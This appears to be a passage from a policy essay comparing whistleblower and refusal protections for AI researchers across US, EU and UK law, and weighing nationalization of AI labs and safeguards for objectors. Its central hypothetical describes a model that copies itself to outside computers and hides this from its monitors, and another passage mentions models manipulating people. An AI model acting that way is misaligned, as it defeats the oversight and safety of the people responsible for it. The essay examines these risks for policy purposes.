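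Under a separate 1998 law, intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in running a secret activity, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so it would not have helped an adviser whose only objection was that the hydrogen bomb was a mistake.

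In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress obtained it after public pressure, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also contained no protection against retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 added some protection, but they leave enforcement to the executive branch and do not let the employee sue.

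Anyone who gives defence secrets to a journalist risks up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act. Good motives are not a legal defence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, was sentenced in 2021 to 45 months. Using official channels first does not rule out prosecution either. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, had helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Act in 2010, but their case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

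### Losing a clearance

A manager may be able to punish a researcher through her security clearance instead of firing her. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide whether the refusal was justified. The Board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but only the executive branch could judge the risk unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

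Egan was not a whistleblower, but in 2000 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a State Department employee who said his clearance had been suspended in retaliation for disclosures. The Board therefore can't order an agency to restore a whistleblower's clearance, though it can reverse an ordinary dismissal. On the same reasoning, a scientist in Oppenheimer's position today could not ask a judge to decide whether he was a security risk.

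In 2014, Congress forbade retaliation through security clearances. Employees can appeal within their agency, which can award up to $300,000 in damages, and a panel of inspectors general can review the result. But no court decides whether the employee should have the clearance, which seriously weakens the protection for government researchers.

### Contractors at the national laboratories

Roy Woodruff had to take his 1987 grievance about his treatment at Livermore to his employer, the University of California, because civil service law did not cover him. The Energy Department's rules for its contractors' staff, in force since 1992, protect an employee who tells the department, Congress or the employer about a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, fraud or gross mismanagement. A department hearing officer can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs.

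A laboratory employee can instead use a general law on federal contractors, passed in 2013. She complains to the department's inspector general, and if that fails, she can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. A similar law covers staff of Pentagon contractors. Both laws exclude most complaints about intelligence agencies' activities, so a researcher who learned about a dangerous model while working for the NSA would probably have to use the urgent-concern route.

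Woodruff might still struggle under these rules. He thought Teller had exaggerated how well a weapon worked, which is not obviously a danger to the public, so he would have had to present it as mismanagement. A concern that a model is unsafe fits the rules more easily. But the contractor rules don't override *Egan*, and a researcher who loses a security clearance can't enter the building where the work is done, which gives the laboratory little reason to keep them.

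### California's law for AI staff

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written to close the gap that *A Right to Warn* had criticized. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids these developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from what the law calls a catastrophic risk.

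Each part of that definition narrows the protection. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Lawful federal government activity does not count, so a safety researcher alarmed by what the military lawfully does with her company's model cannot rely on this part of the law.

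LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts might read "covered employee" to include everyone in information security, or only part of the safety team. The term probably excludes contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

SB 53 also helps people outside the safety team. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law. LawAI explains that an engineer is therefore protected if she tells the authorities that her company is ignoring its published plan, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone might die. A promise like the one Google dropped in 2025 would be harder to ignore quietly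 if it were in such a plan, though a company can still change its plan if it publishes its reasons.

The law also requires the largest companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and legal costs and ask a judge to quickly order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, as in the civil service. The state's fine for retaliation is $10,000, a negligible amount for a leading lab.

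In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53's burden of proof is designed for disputes like this one, but child safety is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so she would have needed to point to a legal violation.

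### Europe and Britain

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help a whistleblower. They can report within the company or to a public authority, and the European AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. They can also go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. Companies cannot use a contract to take these rights away, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason.

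The directive protects reports of breaches of the law, not reports of danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. Many reports of danger from models on the European market should therefore be protected. The Act helps less with models still in testing, because it exempts research and development before release, and it does not cover AI made exclusively for military or national security purposes.

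Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the directive. Its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered" and that telling people is in the public interest. The Act does not require a crime or fifty deaths. The worker can tell the employer, a lawyer or one of a list of official bodies. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so the worker would have to find a listed body whose work covers the expected harm.

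She can also tell a journalist in some circumstances, for example if she has already warned her employer, believes the information is substantially true and is not acting for personal gain. A tribunal then decides whether going to the press was reasonable. Any contract term, including DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism, is void as far as it would stop a protected disclosure. The ban may still apply to other remarks, such as a former engineer's opinion of the company's customers. A disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act gets no protection.

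### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. The bill would apply a standard close to the civil service one to private AI companies. It would protect staff and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers to the public or national security, to managers, regulators or Congress. Those punished for reporting could get their jobs back and receive double back pay.

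Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. The bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", which has no settled meaning, so an employer could point to any response it had made. It does not protect disclosures to the press or address the value of lost shares, which can be most of a researcher's pay. People who work for outside evaluators would have no protection from the lab whose models they test. This gap could soon matter more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

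In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House draft that month, the Great American AI Act, also had a section against retaliation. But the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That might have put parts of SB 53 at risk.

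Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September largely motivated a new bipartisan Senate bill, according to a report that LaCasse relayed in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Yet when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate a week later, they left whistleblower protections out of their minimum demands and listed them among other measures that deserved attention.

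None of these proposals was law in early December. Hashim and colleagues found that the three main safety bills then before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials set binding safety standards. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention whistleblowers. Such standards might still help them, because a researcher who reported a dangerous model could then say that the model broke the law.

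### The same warning in four workplaces

Suppose a researcher finds in testing that a new model can copy itself to outside computers and hide this from its monitors. She thinks it could kill many people. Her managers have read her memo and plan to start using the model next month. Her options depend on whether she is a Pentagon civil servant with a clearance, an employee of the contractor that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a safety researcher at a California AI lab or a researcher at a London AI lab.

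| Employer | Whom she may lawfully tell | What she risks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Managers, the inspector general, the Special Counsel, cleared people in Congress | Her job and clearance; prison if she gives secrets to the press | Merit Systems Protection Board for her job; an internal appeal for her clearance |
| Livermore contractor | Managers, the Energy Department and its inspector general, cleared people in Congress | The same | Energy Department hearing, or federal court; an internal process for her clearance |
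| California lab | Managers with authority over her or the problem, the state attorney general, a federal authority | Her job and unvested shares; a lawsuit if she goes further | A lawsuit for damages, legal costs and an order to stop the retaliation |
| London lab | Managers, a lawyer, a listed official body; the press if that is reasonable | Her job and unvested shares; a lawsuit if a court finds she went too far | Employment tribunal, with no cap on compensation |

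Only the London researcher has a realistic right to go to a newspaper. The Pentagon and Livermore researchers would commit a crime by doing so if their results were classified. The California researcher would not, but SB 53 would not protect her. The law's list of recipients also leaves out outside auditors, so an OpenAI employee who told METR about the danger on her own initiative would risk having no protection. It is unclear whether "a federal authority", which is on the list, includes a member of Congress.

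The government researchers do have better-informed people to tell. An inspector general can demand documents, and a congressional committee can summon officials and cut a programme's budget. California's attorney general, as LawAI points out, has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The state office that receives incident reports also has no clear power to make a company change its plans. So the California researcher could keep her job and the model could still go into use.

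On the law alone, the Pentagon researcher has the best official audience for her warning, but she risks much more by giving it than the California and London researchers do. She can win her case before the Board and still have no clearance. If things go wrong for the other two, they can look for work at another lab, though an employer may be wary of someone who has just reported their previous one.

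### Refusing the work

A researcher may also refuse, on grounds of conscience, to help prepare a model for use. The law treats refusal differently from disclosure because a refusal stops at least one person's work, while a disclosure leaves the employer free to carry on.

A researcher at the Pentagon can refuse an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation. Congress extended this protection to rules and regulations only in 2017, after a court found that Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, had no protection for refusing an order he thought would break contracting regulations. The protection does not cover refusing an order that is dangerous but lawful. California's general labour law draws a similar line. A researcher at an AI company there could refuse to write a safety report she knew to be false, since SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic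 risk, but she could not refuse to work on a model merely because it frightened her.

The Livermore researcher has the clearest right to refuse. The Energy Department's rules protect her refusal if taking part would give her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, her colleagues or the public, even if no law forbids the work. She must first ask her employer to remove the danger, and within 30 days of refusing she must report it and explain why she refused. The rule was written for radiation and explosives, and it is unclear how a hearing officer would apply it to software that has not yet hurt anyone.

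In London she could rely on a law that protects employees who take appropriate steps against a danger they reasonably believe to be "serious and imminent". In 1999 an appeal tribunal found that this could cover a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, because the law also covers danger to people outside the workplace. The danger from a model due to go into use next month might be imminent enough, but the danger from one that might become dangerous after two more years of development almost certainly is not.

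Grassley's bill would add no protection for employees who refuse orders. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to amend it to protect refusals, but only when an employee reasonably believes the order is illegal. That change would not have covered the nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018, because the feature was legal and they objected to the customers it might attract.

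## Would a government AI project give researchers more power or less?

If a government took over AI development, thousands of researchers would have a new employer at once, and therefore different legal protections. Many people have argued for or against a takeover, mostly on grounds of profit, safety, free speech or competition with China. Few of them discuss what would happen to a researcher inside the project who wanted to slow it down, though most of their arguments have implications for that person.

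### The case for public ownership

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a possible public employer in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose that if the two companies fail on the financial markets, the government should turn their research into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and run their data centres like public utilities. Researchers would earn civil service pay and own no shares. Anyone unhappy with that could "go elsewhere", if the remaining private labs could still afford to pay more.

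Schneier and Sanders do not discuss staff who object, but their plan would affect such staff. Employees would have no shares for an employer to threaten to cancel, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements until 2024, and no financial reason to want faster growth. But shares have made some researchers rich enough to resign without worrying about their next job, and a civil servant without that wealth may be more afraid of dismissal. Schneier and Sanders also want the takeover to follow a market collapse, when the shares would have lost much of their value anyway.

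Congress would have more control over a national laboratory than over a private company because it would approve the laboratory's budget every year. A researcher could take a warning to legislators who could cut off the laboratory's funding. Schneier and Sanders also want the models to be open and transparent. In such a laboratory, a researcher could publish a worrying result instead of leaking it.

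An earlier essay on Schneier's website, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, lists Google's firing of "its star ethicist" among the technology companies' ethical failures. The ethicist is evidently Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned. A government laboratory could dismiss an ethicist too. But a public option would operate beside the private labs and give researchers one more place to work, whereas a full government takeover could leave them with only one.

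In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) praises Jacob Coxon for having the "moral rigor" to leave Anthropic and condemns Evan Hubinger and others for continuing to build something they think might kill everyone. He seems to regard leaving as the proper form of objection. In a follow-up, Ackerman says that the companies' owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies over. That law exists to secure supplies for national defence, so officials who used it would probably want more from the researchers.

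In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders mentions the fear that AI could eventually act independently of people, with catastrophic results. He has promised a bill to pause AI development, which suggests that at least one prominent supporter of public ownership would welcome objections from researchers. But researchers could not count on the officials who ended up in charge to share Sanders's views.

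For researchers who object, the best argument for a government project is that a pause would not let another American company take the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government takes direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. She points out that a single project could set one standard for when to stop, whereas Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Researchers who, like Coxon's colleagues, keep working because they fear a faster competitor could then cite only foreign competitors as a reason to continue.

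Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays predicting that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought better security would lengthen the American lead over China, leaving time to work on safety. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI fired him partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security, though OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason. His essays favour a government chain of command over control by a company's chief executive, which implies that worried researchers should take concerns to their superiors and leaves them little room to refuse.

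However, a single private company could also pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI development in companies with shareholders around the world, and includes the option of the government licensing just one such company. The advantage therefore comes from having a single project, whether the government or a company owns it.

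### The case against it

Bostrom, a philosopher, opposes nationalization partly because he wants a "dual veto", with the company and the government each holding significant power. He was worried about coups, but a dual veto would also help staff who object to something, because they would have to persuade only one of the two bodies to stop it. In 2026 Anthropic's managers refused two military uses that the Pentagon wanted, and officials held back a model that Anthropic's managers considered ready. In a nationalized lab, the same leaders would have made both decisions.

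Bostrom also expects that the "security state" would run a nationalized project, and that it would be less transparent than a company. He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. The oversight that Schneier and Sanders hope for would require a much more open project than the Manhattan Project. But private ownership would not guarantee openness either, because the government might, as Bostrom accepts, insist on vetting a private company's technical staff.

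Researchers would find it harder to leave if a government project were the only employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power. One reason is that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. This argument bears on dissent, although it concerns rival companies more than employees. A researcher who resigned from the project could still describe a danger in general terms, but there would be no competing lab to check whether the same thing happened in its own models.

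Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the government could create such a monopoly without buying any company. It could use the Defense Production Act to take control of the necessary computing power, so that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. If it does, a researcher could leave the project but couldn't continue the same work elsewhere in the country.

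Military urgency might also cancel out the advantage of being able to pause. Forethought warns that if the government justified the project as a way to beat China, slowing down could become politically harder, even if the US had a bigger lead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China already called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Some teams inside the project might also race each other. Forethought also thinks regulation could reduce racing between private companies, which would give objectors some of the same benefit without the monopoly.

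The researchers who have written most about soft nationalization expect the government to stop well short of a takeover and instead combine milder measures, such as permanent officials inside the labs, seats on their boards and approval of large training runs. They were writing about policy, not staff protest, but an objector might do fairly well under this arrangement, with an official in the building to talk to, someone with the power to refuse a training run, and several companies to work for. However, these researchers expect that the United States would not choose to slow AI development without an agreement that included China.

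Adam Thierer argues in an essay for R Street that nationalisation would reduce competition, politicise the companies and threaten free speech, because officials could penalise groups and ideas they disliked. He is thinking of people who use AI and does not mention researchers' dissent, but the same officials would also be the researchers' employers. Thierer also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry comes under pressure to protect the companies it regulates. Members of Congress who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI project might likewise be reluctant to hear that it should stop.

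Thierer also complains that government ownership would bring reviews, licences and slower innovation. Researchers who think AI is developing too fast might welcome the slowdown, but it would not in itself give them more power. Managers of a project delayed by purchasing rules could still ignore a warning from their staff.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the opposite political direction. It calls AI "a weapon of class war from above", designed to make labour cheaper, and argues that nationalizing it would not change this. The argument is too sweeping, since a public laboratory could choose different projects. But it is a fair warning to researchers who object to the purpose of their work. At Aldermaston, that purpose stayed the same through two changes of management.

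### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse deals with dissent far more directly than these writers do. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for a government project, several of which would give objectors a formal role.

She would begin by making it routine to report bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, such as every quarter, and each time they increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set multiple. (For their own tests, AI companies had chosen multiples from two, at OpenAI, to six, at Google DeepMind.) Teams would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, well before that ability became dangerous enough to require a pause. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since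 1959. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Compulsory reports should make it easier for researchers to be honest, because filing one is not an accusation. But the reports would go to the project's board, to officials in the executive branch and to the project's own audit and risk teams, all of whom might prefer to keep going. In the version of CRITIC that she describes, any official could write a message but only the National Security Agency could send it on. To bind the project's leaders, the law would have to require that each report go at the same time to someone they did not appoint, such as a congressional committee, and that a training run stop automatically if a report was late.

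For concerns that no report covers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. There, a panel of three people, ideally all from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's technical disagreement with the agency. The panel has to try to resolve the dispute, which she contrasts with channels that only pass an opinion upwards. In the AI project, members of the internal audit team could sit on the panel, a representative could speak for the objector to keep their name secret, and the objector could appeal.

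Hiding the objector's name may be impossible if only four people knew about the problem. Leaders could also easily ignore the panel's decision if it were only advice. It would bind them more if the disputed work had to stop until the panel ruled, the leaders had to answer its findings in writing by a deadline, and appeals went to a body that could overrule the project's director. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had none of these powers.

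Hastings-Woodhouse would also change whistleblower law. The federal agency that handles civil servants' complaints has said it is "untested" whether existing protections cover someone who uses a dissent channel, so she wants Congress to say that they do, for contractors as well as civil servants. She also suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which would help a researcher who could not show that a danger was "substantial and specific". Even with both changes, leaders could still revoke an objector's clearance, and no independent body could restore it unless Congress granted that power.

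Her most far-reaching rules would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run they believed was becoming dangerous. They would contact a designated senior colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the person who stopped the run would have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

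No AI company is known to give junior researchers this much authority. It would let them stop the project only briefly, but it would force the project's leaders to consider their evidence before work continued. Szilard and his co-signers never got that consideration from Truman. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that somebody could use the power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. That version would protect the project from a malicious employee but would return the decision to the people an objector most needs to bypass.

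The project would also stop at planned checkpoints, including before training began, after its first stage, before staff used the model internally and before anyone gave it wider access to data or computers. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. Objectors would benefit because they would no longer have to prove that a model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible yet, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

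All of this depends on a civilian board of technical experts, which she wants Congress to give the legal power to forbid a training run or an internal use of a model. She bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but does not have to follow them, so she would give the AI board more power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closer to what she wants because it can refuse a licence. But Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

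Forethought asks what would "concretely" stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became extremely powerful. It argues that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon than competition between companies. Google's weapons pledge had the same weakness. An Act of Congress would be harder to abandon, but somebody would still have to enforce it against the president's officials.

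Congress could forbid the project to spend money on any training run the board had not approved. Officials who knowingly overspend their legal budget already risk criminal penalties, though prosecutors have apparently never used them. A technical lock might be stronger. Bostrom suggests one to protect foreign investors from an American seizure. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If the members of the AI board held the keys instead, the project's leaders could not simply overrule them. The leaders might still build another data centre without the lock, so the board would need inspectors and a right to see where the chips were.

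### How much delay a walkout causes

If the formal channels fail, researchers can still refuse to work or leave. The delay this causes depends on how much of the project's output they were responsible for and how long the project takes to replace it. As a rough rule:

delay ≈ share of output lost × months needed to replace it

A project that loses a tenth of its output for six months is 0.6 months behind where it would have been. The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

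| Invented case | Output lost | Part of the loss that AI agents cover | Months to replace | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group leaves | 10% | None | 6 | 0.6 months |
| Most of the key researchers leave | 60% | None | 9 | 5.4 months |
| The same people leave, but AI agents take over much of their work | 60% | Four-fifths | 9 | About 1.1 months |

In the last case, the agents reduce the loss from 60% to 12%, and 12% of nine months is about 1.1 months. The rule assumes the lost output returns all at once at the end. If replacements arrived at a steady rate, each delay would be about half as long.

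The rule's most important omission is where researchers go after they leave. If they join a rival or start one, as Anthropic's founders did, their old employer falls behind but the rival speeds up, and AI development as a whole may not slow down. A walkout at one private lab could therefore delay that lab by the full 5.4 months but delay the industry by much less.

The rule also treats all output as interchangeable. A lab that is short of chips may lose little output when some researchers leave, because the others can use the same chips. A project that needs one new idea might be delayed for years if the only person likely to have it leaves, or not at all if someone else has it the next week. And if safety researchers leave, the models may come out on schedule but with worse testing, which is the opposite of what they wanted.

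Finally, a threat can work without causing any delay. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman before its staff carried out their threat to leave. In such cases, the rule measures what managers would lose by refusing a demand. They would probably give up a small contract to avoid a 5.4-month delay, but they might accept that delay if the staff demanded that they stop work for a year.

### Scarce researchers and automated research

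Evidence on pay suggests that a few researchers had a lot of leverage in 2026. Curi reported that companies offered the best researchers enormous pay packages, broad freedom to criticise the industry on social media, and favourable vesting schedules, which can make leaving less expensive. A company would be unlikely to offer such terms if it could find an equally good replacement within a month. But pay is only indirect evidence of how much work would stop without these researchers. A lab might pay that much for a small advantage, or to keep someone from joining a rival. Most employees also do not have offers like these.

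A government monopoly would change each part of the calculation. It would have more researchers, drawn from all the old companies, so the same number of leavers would remove a smaller share of its output. Hiring replacements from outside could take longer because they would need security clearances. If clearances added three months to the nine in the invented example, the delay would grow from 5.4 months to 7.2. There would also be no domestic rival for the leavers to speed up, so more of the delay would last.

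A mass resignation from a single government project could therefore slow American AI more than the same resignation from one private lab, but it would be much harder to organise. Researchers would be giving up their whole line of work, possibly under surveillance and without being able to explain publicly what had alarmed them. No domestic rival could offer them all similar jobs, the way Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Schneier and Sanders's plan might be best for objectors, since government researchers could still move to private labs, but their resignations would then slow American AI less.

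Automation weakens the threat of leaving under either kind of ownership, because AI agents can fill in for people who leave. It is hard to say how far this had gone by late 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60% of their work. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. If AI agents covered only a fifth of the loss in the invented example, the delay would fall from 5.4 months to 4.3. Models have improved a great deal since the survey, and in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that by July 2026 leading companies thought this could be close.

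These figures do not measure the effect of a walkout. Staff who use Claude for 60% of their work still choose the problems and check the results, and if they left, the agents might produce a lot of work that nobody could trust. But the colleagues who stayed could each supervise more agents. The delay would become large again only if supervisors left as well as ordinary researchers, and supervisors are more likely to be senior managers with a stake in the project's success.

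Automation also reduces the number of witnesses. If a hundred people work on a model, several may see a worrying test result, and any of them could report it. If five people and many AI agents do the same work, the leaders have fewer people to persuade or watch. This would weaken disclosure as well as refusal. The effect would be more severe in a secret government project, where outside researchers could not study the model themselves.

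Private owners might automate research faster, because they would save on high salaries and could fall behind a competitor if they waited. A government project would save less because civil service pay is lower, but its leaders might value AI agents that need no security clearances and can't talk to journalists. Neither employer has much reason to preserve its researchers' bargaining power.

Researchers could keep some power if the rules required their approval. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to limit what AI systems may do in the project's own research, and to increase human oversight as those systems speed up the research. If the law required a named researcher to sign off each major training run, that person could refuse even if AI agents had done all the preparation. The project's leaders could still look for somebody more willing to sign, so the law would also have to prevent them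 from replacing a reviewer just for refusing.
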